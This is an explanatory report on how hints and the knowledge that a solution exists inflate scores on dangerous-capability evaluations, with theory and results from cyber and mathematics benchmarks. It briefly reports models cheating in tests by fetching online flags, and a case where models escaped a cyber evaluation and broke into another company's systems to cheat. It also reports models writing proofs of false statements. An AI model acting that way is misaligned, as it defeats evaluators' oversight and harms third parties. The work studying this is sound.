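# How knowing that a solution exists changes the results of dangerous-capability evaluations

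## What a capability evaluation tells the model in advance

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could lead to serious harm, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes run them too. The evaluator already has a solution to most of the tasks, and the way they set a task tells the model something about that solution, if only that it exists.

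A score on a capability evaluation can reflect either of two abilities, blind discovery or rediscovery. Blind discovery means finding a solution without being told whether one exists, where it is or what it looks like. Rediscovery means finding a solution the evaluator already knows, with or without hints. A hint is any information about the solution that the model gets through the task, the prompt, the tools or the choice of material. Hints make the work easier, so a model may pass a hinted test well before it can find anything blind.

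### Who runs the tests, and what a score decides

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's overview of industry practice, describes three common kinds of assessment. A relative assessment compares a new model's scores with those of an older model the developer already judged safe enough. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that experts believe an attacker needs to cause serious harm. A threat simulation acts out a large part of an attack, often with one group of people using the model and another working without it. Relative and bottleneck assessments rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a standard way.

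Governments have their own evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), draws on its work testing models with leading American AI organisations.

Several large developers have published documents, usually called safety frameworks, that set out how they will act on evaluation results. In its framework, a developer names in advance the capabilities that would carry intolerable risk without safeguards. A release threshold is a capability level at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards or to withholding the model, though the wording varies between developers. In a sample framework from the evaluation group METR (2025), the developer compares the test results with a set of risk tiers, then weighs the safeguards against the measured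 risk, and only then decides whether to go on developing, releasing or using the model.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 introduction from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous, however impressive it is, only if it weakens a real obstacle on a believable route to harm. If attackers are held back because nobody knows where the flaws are, a hint in the test that reveals the location removes that obstacle before the model starts work.

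### Some terms

Cybersecurity evaluators usually test agents, and rarely test models that only answer questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines an agent as a system that uses tools, works in a loop and decides for itself how to approach a task. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, context and repeated attempts. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, attempts and training that an evaluator uses to bring out the best a model can do. In principle, it differs from hinting because it draws on abilities the model already has, while a hint supplies part of what the model would otherwise have to find.

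An attempt is one run at one task, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Evaluators often give a model several attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds, a measure called "pass@k" for k attempts. A model with a 10 per cent pass rate on single attempts would score about 65 per cent at pass@10, if the attempts are independent.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit, and a patch is a change that removes it. A zero-day vulnerability is one the software's maintainers don't yet know about. A one-day vulnerability is already public, often with a patch that many users have yet to install. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can attack a set of real web applications containing both kinds of vulnerability.

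"Zero-day" and "one-day" are also names for test conditions. In a zero-day setting the agent gets no description of the vulnerability, and in a one-day setting it gets a description of a vulnerability that is already public. An evaluator can therefore run a zero-day test on a flaw that somebody fixed years ago, as long as the agent gets no description of it. An agent that succeeds in such a test has still only rediscovered a known flaw.

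### Why evaluators use tasks with known answers

Evaluations use tasks with known solutions mainly because they are easier to grade. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 tasks built from old vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. Google's automated testing service had found the flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs, and the maintainers had since patched them. For each flaw, the benchmark has the program before and after the patch, and an input that crashes the unpatched version. The agent must produce its own crashing input. The grader runs that input on both versions and records a success only if it crashes just the unpatched one. No person has to judge the result, and another laboratory can repeat the test later on a different model.

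*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a successor to *CyberGym*, takes the same approach. Its design goals include realism, reproducibility and scale, and its 920 tasks come mainly from historical vulnerabilities. Known answers also let an experimenter control how much help a model gets by preparing graded hints, which would be impossible for an unsolved problem. For the hints in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), a strong model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, a grader kept the correct ones until every problem had ten, and another model rewrote each solution to stop just short of the answer.

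When evaluators don't have a known answer to check against, grading becomes the bottleneck. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave recent GPT models 200 conjectures sampled from new mathematics papers. The models returned 70 proposed counterexamples and 55 proposed proofs, and a fresh copy of the same model accepted 84 per cent of them. The study did not include checking by experts, so it gives no firm pass rate.

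Automatic grading is convenient, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that it pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score and away from what they care about. In *CyberGym*, for example, agents found 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities while trying to reproduce old flaws. An input that also crashes the patched program fails the benchmark's test, so a real discovery of this kind counts as a miss.

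### The ladder of information

A task can give away a little or a lot about its solution, as an example from outside computing shows. The treasurer of a village choir has 40 pages of accounts with 25 entries on each. On page 23, somebody has entered the £154 cost of hiring a hall as £514. The treasurer asks a friend to check the accounts and can choose how much to tell the friend beforehand.

| Rung | What the treasurer says | What is left for the friend to do |
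|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Are these in order?" | Decide whether there is any mistake at all, and when to stop looking |
| Existence | "There is a mistake in here." | Search 1,000 entries, knowing that "no mistake" is the wrong answer |
| Direction | "We spent less than this shows." | Look for spending that is too high or should not be there |
| Location | "It is on page 23." | Check 25 entries |
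| Type of flaw | "Somebody swapped two digits." | Compare the digits of those entries with the receipts |
| Mechanism | "Whoever copied the hall invoice swapped its first two digits, and that inflated the total." | Correct one entry and the total |
| Full answer | "The hall cost £154, so the total is £360 too high." | Confirm it |

The existence hint changes how the friend works, though it looks like the least helpful of these because it does not shorten the list of entries. A friend who knows there is a mistake goes through the accounts again after reaching page 40 with nothing to report, when it would otherwise be reasonable to hand them back as clean. False alarms also matter less, so a friend with a few doubtful entries can name the most likely one without having to decide whether it is suspicious enough to bother the treasurer with.

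Real tests do not add hints one at a time. *CyberGym* has four levels. At Level 0, the agent gets the unpatched source code and no description. Level 1, the standard task, adds most of the hints at once, in a description that covers the flaw's approximate location, type and root cause. Level 2 adds the crash record, with function names and line numbers, and Level 3 adds the patch itself. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) treats Level 1 as the most realistic and objects that Levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. That objection is fair if the task is to reproduce a reported bug, but if the task is to find the bug, Level 1 already leaks part of the solution. *CyberGym* also excluded candidate tasks whose source material was too vague about location and cause, which makes sense for a reproduction test but favors tasks with detailed hints.

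Liu and colleagues separate the levels of information more cleanly in their web tasks. At the lowest level, their agents get only the address of a web application, then the pages that contain vulnerabilities, then the type of each vulnerability. Neither benchmark includes a target without a flaw, so an agent that always assumes there is something to find will always be right.

### Hints in the wording of the task

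Evaluators often give an existence hint without meaning to. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reproduces an agent prompt that describes the supplied code as "the vulnerable source of the target project", and the file containing that code is named "repo-vul.tar.gz". An evaluator who deleted the description of the flaw from this prompt could still leave the existence hint in both the phrase and the file name.

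Capture-the-flag exercises are puzzles from hacking competitions in which the player breaks into a vulnerable system or searches through files to recover a secret string, the flag. The format means the player knows from the start that a flag exists and that somebody has built a route to it. Often the player also knows what the flag looks like. CAISI published a transcript in which OpenAI's GPT-5 searched a web page for the letters "HTB" because flags in that competition contain them. The Frontier Model Forum says such exercises capture only limited aspects of real cyber threats, and they surely leave out the uncertainty about whether there is any way in.

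"Prove that" does the same in mathematics, and also indicates which way to argue, because it implies that the statement is true. There is good evidence that models accept this implication without checking it. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, altered them so that each statement was false but plausible, and asked models to prove the results. GPT-5, the most resistant of the eleven models, still produced a "proof" 28.5 per cent of the time. To test whether models believed the false statements, *BrokenMath* also asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each. It complied in 97.7 per cent of cases, which suggests that the wording of the request largely determined which side it argued.

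Models also relied on the wording more when the mathematics was hard for them. GPT-5 accepted the false version of a proof problem 20.8 per cent of the time when it could solve the original, and 47.2 per cent of the time when it could not. This suggests that a true direction hint would help most near the limit of a model's ability, which is what a capability test is supposed to measure. The experiment does not measure that benefit, because all its hints were false.

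Jenne and colleagues used a more neutral prompt in their first round, telling the model to "prove or refute" each conjecture and allowing it to answer "unresolved". Even then, the model had a faint hint that each conjecture was true, because mathematicians tend to conjecture things they think are true. In this sample the hint may well have been misleading, since proposed counterexamples outnumbered proposed proofs.

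### What a pass with a hint establishes

Suppose an evaluator passes any model that solves at least half of a set of tasks. Assume that more capable models solve more of the tasks, both with and without a hint, and that the hint never lowers a model's score. Then the minimum capability needed to pass with the hint is no higher than the minimum needed without it, and it is lower if the hint raises scores near the pass mark.

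A hint lowers the capability threshold for passing from *c*₀ to *c*₁. Every model between the two thresholds would pass with the hint and fail without it, so a pass with the hint shows that the model has reached *c*₁ but not that it is capable of blind discovery.

Failing a hinted test is more informative than passing one. A model that fails even with the hint is below *c*₁, and therefore below *c*₀, provided the evaluator has elicited its capabilities properly and run enough attempts to rule out bad luck. Hinted tests are therefore much better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming it. This can suit developers, who the Frontier Model Forum notes may prefer to send too many models on for closer testing, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra assessment. It is a mistake, however, to treat a hinted pass as proof that a model can make discoveries unaided.

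The argument gives the sign of the gap but not its size, which depends on the hint and the task. The gap can be large. In *AgentCyberRange*, the best system's score on web attacks rose from 16.1 to 33.0 per cent when it had more concrete hints. The argument also assumes that hints never hurt, but they can, as the false statements in *BrokenMath* show.

### Hints, memory and hindsight

People often confuse three reasons for discounting a success on a known problem. In the choir example, the treasurer might have told the friend that the accounts contain a mistake, which is an existence hint. Or the friend might have checked the same accounts last year and remember the hall hire. This is equivalent to contamination, where a model has seen the answer, or material that gives it away, in training. The third reason is hindsight. The treasurer might look at £514 after the correction and decide that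 anybody would have spotted the mistake, but this is an error in the treasurer's judgement and has no effect on how the friend did.

Contamination and the knowledge that a solution exists need separate remedies. Evaluators deal with contamination by keeping test material out of training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes an American government programme, begun in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers cannot see, which the headline calls "blind test data". A model taking such a test may still learn from the question that an answer exists. The same is true of *First Proof*, a set of research problems whose contributors had solved them but not yet published the proofs. Wang and colleagues checked for contamination with 139 more recent vulnerabilities and found no strong effect. This suggests that memorisation was not a major factor, but the check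 did not test the effect of what the task description gives away.

An agent can also come across the answer during the test. CAISI calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from contamination in training. In its logs of a capture-the-flag benchmark, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge using a flag or walkthrough from the internet. CSIS recounts a far more serious case from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a cyber evaluation and broke into another company's systems to get information that helped them cheat. On the ladder, a walkthrough is a full answer that the agent gets through its tools. Fresh test material does not prevent solution contamination if the agent can reach the solution, so evaluators have to restrict the agent's access and check the transcripts afterwards.

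Hindsight is harder to remove, because the person who sets a known-answer task has seen the answer. Petrov and colleagues used this effect deliberately. They wanted false statements whose errors would be easy to see next to the original problem and solution, but hard to see without them. The same statement can therefore look easy to the evaluator and be hard for the model. How often people or models solve the problem without having seen the solution is a better guide to its difficulty, although that rate also depends on what they know when they start.

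## Theory: how much a hint is worth

The gap between a hinted and an unhinted score depends on how much the hint narrows the possible solutions. Researchers usually measure information in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. A hint that narrows eight equally likely possibilities down to one is worth three bits.

### Counting the hints a proof needs

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, published a simplified proof and their own comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. In his comments, Timothy Gowers asked how hard the proof had been to find.

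Gowers starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given text. He replaces the computer with an expert and the program with hints. The difficulty of a proof is then the length, in bits, of the shortest sequence of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. But he notes that an expert can do without a *k*-bit hint by trying all 2^*k* sequences of that length. He therefore adjusts the measure to something like 2^*k* + *t*, where *t* is the time the expert needs to reconstruct the proof given the hints.

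Suppose an expert would need 10,000 hours to find a proof without hints, 500 hours with the best five-bit hint and 50 hours with the best twelve-bit hint. If trying one hint sequence takes an hour, the totals including guessing time are about 10,000, 532 and 4,146 hours. The five-bit hint gives the lowest total, so the difficulty is 532. Longer hints save working time, but each extra bit doubles the time needed to guess the hint.

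The sum is optimistic because it assumes that the expert can dismiss a wrong hint in an hour. Gowers notes that it leaves out the time spent exploring the possible hints, and says one can adjust for that. If the expert needed the full 500 hours to rule out each of the 32 sequences, the search could take 16,000 hours, which is worse than having no plan. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) starts from an older result by Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff that has this multiplied form. A general solver needs at most 2^*ℓ* times as long as the best specialised solver for the task, where *ℓ* is the number of bits needed to describe the specialised solver. Under either formula, the time needed to guess a missing hint grows exponentially with the hint's length.

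For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint is "Look for a counterexample". His second is "Take the best known construction and generalize it." The best known construction was Erdős's square grid of points. To generalize it, a mathematician can treat the points as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole, and then try the same construction in a richer number system. The third hint, from Will Sawin, another of the nine, is to use a sequence of ever larger number systems while limiting the size of the prime ideals, which take the place of prime numbers in those systems. Sawin thought this hint would bring substantial progress but probably would not reduce the rest to an exercise.

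Gowers suspects that the whole sequence would be fairly short. Many of the ideas were already in the literature, and an expert who knows it needs no hint to use them. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture, about the number of different distances between points, would need a much longer sequence. He admits to "speculating wildly" here, and he did not count the bits for either proof. If he is right, an evaluator could largely give away the unit distance disproof in a few sentences.

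### Hints that nobody expects

To measure the length of a hint, Gowers imagines a "hint book" that gives the most commonly useful hints the shortest codes. "Look for a counterexample" and "look for a proof" might be its two one-bit entries. He argues that "look for a counterexample" was worth more than one bit in this case, because hardly anybody expected there to be one. Gowers had thought a little about the problem himself and had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture.

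Surprisal is the standard way to account for what a solver already believes. If a solver gives a statement probability *p* before learning that it is true, learning it is worth log₂(1/*p*) bits. A mathematician who gives a conjecture a 0.05 chance of being false gets about 4.3 bits from learning that it is false, but less than 0.1 bits from learning that it is true.

These bits correspond to working time if people divide their effort according to their beliefs. Suppose a disproof takes 40 hours of work, and the mathematician spends 5 per cent of their time looking for one. The direction hint cuts the total time from 800 hours to 40, a factor of 20, or about 2 to the power 4.3.

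A solver that divides its time equally between proof and disproof would need only 80 hours, so the same hint halves its time, which makes the hint worth one bit. Anybody who can run two copies of a model, one on each side, can get the same benefit. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, says that AI often gets its most surprising results by persevering with approaches a person might dismiss. A direction hint may therefore be worth less to such a model than to the mathematicians who had neglected the problem. The hint would also have supplied only one of the four things Bloom thinks a human discoverer needed. The others were time on the problem, faith in generalising the old construction, and enough knowledge of a specialised branch of number theory.

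The value of a direction hint also depends on the choice of test problems. If 5 per cent of conjectures are false and a solver knows this, the hint is worth about 0.3 bits on average. If an evaluator builds the test from famous, unexpected disproofs, the hint is worth about 4.3 bits on each problem.

### Where to look

A hint that identifies one of *M* equally likely places is worth log₂ *M* bits. In the choir's accounts, naming the page (one of 40) is worth 5.3 bits, and naming the entry on that page (one of 25) is worth another 4.6. Together they identify one entry in 1,000, which is worth about 10 bits.

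The same calculation applies to software. If a file has 4,461 lines and the evaluator supplies only the 179-line routine that contains the flaw, this identifies one of about 25 pieces of that size, which is also worth about 4.6 bits. Without the hint, a solver who checked the pieces in random order would need 13 checks on average to find the right one. The hint therefore makes the search about 13 times shorter, rather than the 25 times that 4.6 bits implies, because the solver never checks the same piece twice.

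In practice, the places are seldom equally likely. A specialist might already give that routine a one-in-four chance because it handles data from strangers, so the hint would be worth only 2 bits. It would be worth more than 4.6 bits to someone who thought the routine was especially safe.

The length of a hint is a poor measure of how much it narrows the search. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) treats the prompt as a channel that carries a limited amount of useful information about the task. If there are 1,000 equally likely tasks and the prompt conveys fewer than about 9 bits, the model must confuse some of them, however long the prompt is.

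A similar limit applies to what a model can learn by asking questions. In *Re-Search* (2026), a model asks questions about a hidden solution. If each answer is one of |*A*| options, then *T* answers carry at most *T* log₂ |*A*| bits about the solution. Ten yes-or-no answers could be just enough to identify the wrong entry in the choir's accounts, but ten badly chosen questions might reveal almost nothing. The same bound should apply to an automatic grader that returns "pass" or "fail" on repeated submissions. The bound doesn't cover background reading, and *Re-Search* points out that a survey can leak the solution if somebody used the solution to write it. An evaluator who selects a few relevant files for an agent may be giving a location hint in the same way.

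### When to give up

How much an existence hint is worth depends on when the solver would otherwise give up. Suppose a solver thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a solution exists. It searches until a real solution would have escaped it with probability e⁻², or about 0.135. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a solution exists is now

0.1 × 0.135 / (0.1 × 0.135 + 0.9) ≈ 0.015.

At 1.5 per cent, most solvers would quit. After the same failed search, a solver who knows that a solution exists would conclude only that it had not found the solution yet.

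The effect on test scores can be large. Suppose it takes 20 hours to search that thoroughly, and the solver has the same chance of finding an existing solution in every hour, about 9.5 per cent. Suppose also that finding a solution is worth 200 hours of work, so another hour is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.5 per cent. The solver with the existence hint always has a reason to go on. The solver without it starts with a chance of about 0.95 per cent an hour, which falls below 0.5 per cent after seven hours, so it stops. Although both are equally good at searching, the solver without the hint would find half of the existing solutions in its seven hours, while the hinted solver would find 98 per cent of them in 40 hours.

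The hint also becomes more valuable as the search goes on. It is worth log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, at the start and about 6.1 bits after 20 hours without a solution.

Achille and Soatto relate the general question of when an AI agent should stop to the "Pandora's box" problem, in which a searcher pays to open boxes with uncertain prizes and has to choose which box to open next and when to stop. An existence hint makes the closed boxes look more promising. How far this applies to a tested model depends on the evaluator's rules. The hint would mainly affect the final report of an agent that has to use up a fixed budget, but it would also affect how long an agent searches if the agent can submit "no flaw found" at any time.

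### False alarms

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one of them contains a serious flaw. A model examines each function separately and classifies it as flawed or sound. It always flags the flawed function, but it also flags 1 per cent of the sound ones, which is its false positive rate. It will therefore flag about 100 sound functions along with the flawed one, so only about 1 per cent of its reports will be correct.

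A test that supplies only the flawed function would miss all the false alarms and give this model a perfect score. Choosing the function for the model is worth log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, far more than the 4.6 bits for choosing a routine within one file.

The false positive rate would have to fall to 0.01 per cent before half the reports were right. Asking the model to review its own reports may help. If this second review had an independent 1 per cent error rate, it would leave one false alarm. But a second copy of the same model is likely to make some of the same mistakes, so the errors will not be independent. To measure the false positive rate, an evaluator has to include sound functions in the test. The patched version of the flawed function is a natural choice, and researchers who tried this found that models do report flaws in patched code.

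### How much of the answer a long prompt contains

At the far end of the ladder, a prompt can contain so much that the question hardly affects the model's answer. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability *p* when a very long prompt comes before the question. Replacing the question with another of the same length and with the same last token (a word or part of a word) barely changes that probability, provided the answer is longer than the question. This is because the question's influence on the output shrinks as the prompt grows.

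If a model gives the same answer whatever the question is, the answer must have come from the prompt. Yu and colleagues conclude that when a model solves a mathematical problem with a very long prompt, whoever wrote the prompt has probably encoded the answer in it. The theorem also implies a rough figure for how much of the answer the prompt supplies. If the model succeeds half the time, and swapping in an unrelated question lowers the probability of the same answer by at most 10 per cent, the model would still give that answer with probability at least 0.45. The prompt has therefore supplied all but about 1.2 bits of it. The theorem's weakness is that "very long" depends on the model, and Yu and colleagues do not give a length for any real one.

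They also prove that a short prompt can improve a long answer only slightly per token, on average. This conflicts less than it appears to with Gowers's view that one short hint can be decisive, because small improvements multiply over a long proof. Adding 0.01 to the logarithm of each token's probability makes a proof of 10,000 tokens e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. The short prompt in their experiment left every score unchanged, which is unsurprising because it only asked for a strict step-by-step proof and contained no information about any solution.

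The more useful part of the experiment compares larger hints. Yu and colleagues gave four models 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. For each problem, they wrote a hint about a tenth as long as the solution that gave the core idea but left out key steps. In another condition, the model got all 90 hints at once and had to work out which one applied.

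| Problems solved, out of 90 | No hint, one attempt | No hint, ten attempts | Matching hint, one attempt | All 90 hints, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 12 | 13 | 42 | 30 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 21 | 72 | 61 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30 | 45 | 75 | 59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 76 | 84 | 77 |

With the matching hint, Qwen-14B solved more problems than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B solved without one. An evaluator who compared those two scores would rank the models in the wrong order. The hints were generous, though. One specified which quantities to name, the resulting equations and how to combine them. That is close to the mechanism on the ladder, so the table is little help in predicting the effect of an existence or direction hint.

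When the models were given all 90 hints, they had to choose the right one themselves, which amounts to supplying log₂ 90, or about 6.5, bits of information. They did worse than when given only the matching hint, but far better than with no hint. In one failure, a model applied a counting method from another problem's hint to a question about logarithms. The models still gave different answers to different problems, so even 90 hints were not long enough for the theorem's effect to dominate.

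### The same hint for different solvers

Ten attempts can make success at most ten times as likely as one attempt, a gain of 3.3 bits. The table allows a rough comparison between extra attempts and a hint. Going from one attempt to ten let Qwen-14B solve 2 more problems, while the matching hint let it solve 53 more. For GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger model, the gains were 17 and 25 problems. Only the stronger model could make up for much of the missing hint by trying again.

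*The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) defines a prompt's value relative to a particular model and a particular result. It compares the computing the model needs to reproduce the result with and without the prompt. The computing needed is the amount used per attempt divided by the probability that an attempt succeeds. A prompt is worth *b* bits if the typical amount needed without it is 2^*b* times the amount needed with it.

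For example, suppose that without a hint a model thinks for 4,000 tokens and then succeeds one time in 64. The expected cost is 256,000 tokens. With the hint it thinks for 1,000 tokens and succeeds one time in four, which costs 4,000. The ratio is 64, so the hint is worth 6 bits. Four of those bits come from the better odds and two from the shorter thinking. (Pass also counts the cost of reading the prompt and writing the answer, which this example ignores.)

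Pass tried the measure on twelve school mathematics problems with a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The hint was the first step of a correct solution, and he ran the model 64 times on each problem with it and 64 times without. The hint clearly helped on six problems, and on the other six its effect was harmful, negligible or mixed. On five of the six problems where it helped, it made the right answer less likely if the model had to answer at once, and helped only after the model had thought for a while. In a preliminary test, the same step helped much less when placed in the user's message than in the model's own reasoning. Twelve easy problems and one small model are too few to establish how often hints fail in general, but they show that a true hint can be useless to a particular solver.

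True hints, like false ones, can therefore hurt performance, and the number of bits a hint is worth may differ between models. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which grades test items by their complexity for a reference language model, notes that an item may look easy only because of how that model splits text into tokens.

For a capability evaluation, the most practical version of Pass's measure uses an automatic check. The evaluator runs the model with and without the hint, records the resources each run uses to reach a verified solution, and takes the logarithm of the ratio of the medians. The median is infinite if the model fails in more than half of its runs, which is likely in blind discovery. Pass's definition allows other cut-offs, so an evaluator could compare the 10th percentiles instead, as long as at least a tenth of the runs succeed.

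### When checking is cheap

A hint's value in bits measures how many times longer the search takes without it, but the time it saves also depends on how long each candidate takes to test. Suppose again that the flaw is in one of 10,000 functions, so a hint that gives its location is worth 13.3 bits. The hint saves less than three hours if a machine can test each function in one second, but up to 27 years if an expert needs a full day for each.

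Achille and Soatto point out that a solver with a reliable checker needs only time, not information, to succeed, because it can try every candidate until one passes. A quick check, such as *CyberGym*'s crash test, also filters out the 100 false alarms, since a crash proves that there is a flaw. It is less useful as a replacement for an existence hint, because a thousand inputs that fail to crash the program do not prove that it has no flaws.

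Checks on partial progress shorten the search even more. A solver that can test a ten-bit hint only as a whole may have to try 1,024 versions, but one that can check each bit as it goes needs at most 20 tries. Gowers's tree of hints would be quick to explore in a subject where wrong branches soon look wrong, and very slow in one where they look promising for months.

An encryption key can be quick to check but infeasible to find. *Artificiality's First Exam* uses ciphers as an example of a rule that is short to state and easy to run forwards, but hard to reverse. A 128-bit key fits into 16 characters, and a computer can test a guess almost instantly. At a billion guesses a second, trying every key would still take about 10²² years.

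## Controlled experiments: cyber benchmarks that vary what the agent is told

The most direct way to measure the value of a hint is to give the same agent the same task with and without it. Cybersecurity suits this kind of experiment because a known flaw usually comes with a description, a crash record and a patch, and the experimenter can provide or withhold each one.

### GPT-4 with and without the official description

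*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 15 public vulnerabilities in websites, server software and Python packages. All but one came from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number and a short description. The agent was a 91-line program that gave a language model a browser, a terminal, a code interpreter and web search. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87 per cent) when given the CVE description and one (7 per cent) without it. Nine other models exploited none even with the description.

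The 87 per cent is a pass@5 score, meaning that at least one of five attempts succeeded. Single attempts with the description succeeded 40 per cent of the time. The blind score rests on one success in 15, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 to about 32 per cent. Even the top of that range is far below 87 per cent, so the small sample alone doesn't explain the gap.

Finding the flaw was only part of the difficulty. Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, but it exploited only one of them. At its success rate with the descriptions, it should have exploited about four. So either the description also helped with the exploitation, or the search used up effort that the agent needed later. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Without the description, the agent typically settled on one type of attack and tried variations on it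 without going back to consider others. It also took slightly fewer actions on average than it did with the description (21.3 against 24.3), although it had more to do. The prompt urged it not to give up, and Fang and colleagues suspect that the limit on how much text the model could handle at once cut its runs short.

Memory does not explain much of the result. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, and it exploited nine of these when given the description. The five flaws it identified without the description also all seem to have become public after the cutoff. Fang and colleagues report that it identified 55.6 per cent of the flaws after the cutoff, which cannot be a share of 11 but fits five out of nine.

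Web search is a more serious problem. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, objected that the dataset consisted largely of simple flaws with exploits already published online, which the agent could have looked up. If it did, the CVE description would have worked as a search term, and the 80-point gap would partly reflect how much easier it is to find an exploit online than to find a flaw in a program. The public version of the study leaves out the prompt, which makes this harder to check.

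### When the blind agent can choose its target

Some of the same researchers later built *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a larger test with tighter rules, from 40 web vulnerabilities rated "critical" and published within six weeks in 2024. They ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds. In the zero-day setting, the agent got the application's address and a list of eight outcomes that counted as a successful attack, such as logging in as the administrator or reading a protected database table. In the one-day setting, it also got the official description of the flaw. The best success rates were 13 per cent in the zero-day setting and 25 per cent in the one-day.

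This gap of 12 points is much smaller than the 80 points for GPT-4, and the scoring explains some of the difference. An agent passed if it achieved any of the eight outcomes, whichever flaw it used. One of the scaffolds, AutoGPT, did better over five attempts without the description than with it. Zhu and colleagues found in its logs that the agent had sometimes discovered a flaw that was easier to exploit than the described one. In a payroll application, for example, the described flaw was on an inner page, but AutoGPT got in through the login form.

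The zero-day score therefore measures whether an agent can break in by any route, while the one-day score is closer to measuring whether it can exploit a particular flaw. The looser scoring is more sensible for judging danger, since an attacker does not care which flaw works. But it makes the difference between the two scores understate how much a description helps an agent exploit the flaw it describes.

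Runs with the description cost the same or slightly more, perhaps because an agent with a lead keeps working on it. Even the zero-day agents had a hint that a vulnerability existed, because the task told them to exploit the application's vulnerability, and every application had a critical one.

### From bare source code to the patch

Wang and colleagues varied the information more widely, using the four levels of *CyberGym* described earlier. They tested GPT-4.1 in OpenHands, a general coding scaffold. It reproduced 9.4 per cent of the vulnerabilities at Level 1, where it had a description of the flaw. Its success rate was much lower at Level 0, where it had only the source code, and much higher with the crash record at Level 2 and the patch at Level 3.

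A short description can narrow the search greatly in programs this large. The median description has 24 words, while the median program has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code. If every file were equally likely to contain the flaw, naming the right one would provide about 10 bits of information. However, without the description (Level 0), the agent found slightly more flaws that were still present in the patched version of the program, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its greater freedom to explore.

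They then tried something much closer to blind discovery. They gave the same agent the latest versions of 431 software projects, containing 1,748 programs, and asked it to find any vulnerability it could. It produced 16 crashes, which a manual check reduced to eight distinct flaws. This result can't be compared directly with the 9.4 per cent at Level 1, because nobody knows how many flaws the programs contained and therefore what share the agent missed.

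These scores date from 2025, and newer models are far better at reproducing known flaws. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested three systems on 209 public memory-safety vulnerabilities, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. The agents got diagnostic information from a crash, roughly the help *CyberGym* gives at Level 2. GPT-5.5 reproduced 201 of the flaws (96 per cent), Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 167 and GPT-5.3-Codex reproduced 161. A further hint could add almost nothing to the best model's score, but removing the diagnostics could still lower it substantially.

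In the most informative condition, the agent gets the patch. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tests whether agents can use a patch to attack the older version of a program when they have the compiled software but no source code. In 17 of 26 successful runs, information from the patch pointed directly to the flaw the agent exploited, so the patch probably mattered in those runs. An evaluator can't estimate from this sample how often a patch helps, because it leaves out every run in which an agent studied the patch and failed.

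### The location matters more than the type

The web tasks of Liu and colleagues reveal the vulnerable pages before the type of flaw, so they can show which of these two hints helps more. The table gives the share of 110 vulnerabilities that each system exploited. The first three columns of figures are averages for a single attempt, and the last combines the successes from three attempts without a hint.

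| System | Address only (%) | Plus vulnerable pages (%) | Plus type of flaw (%) | Address only, three attempts combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 26.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 20.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 18.2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 8.2 |

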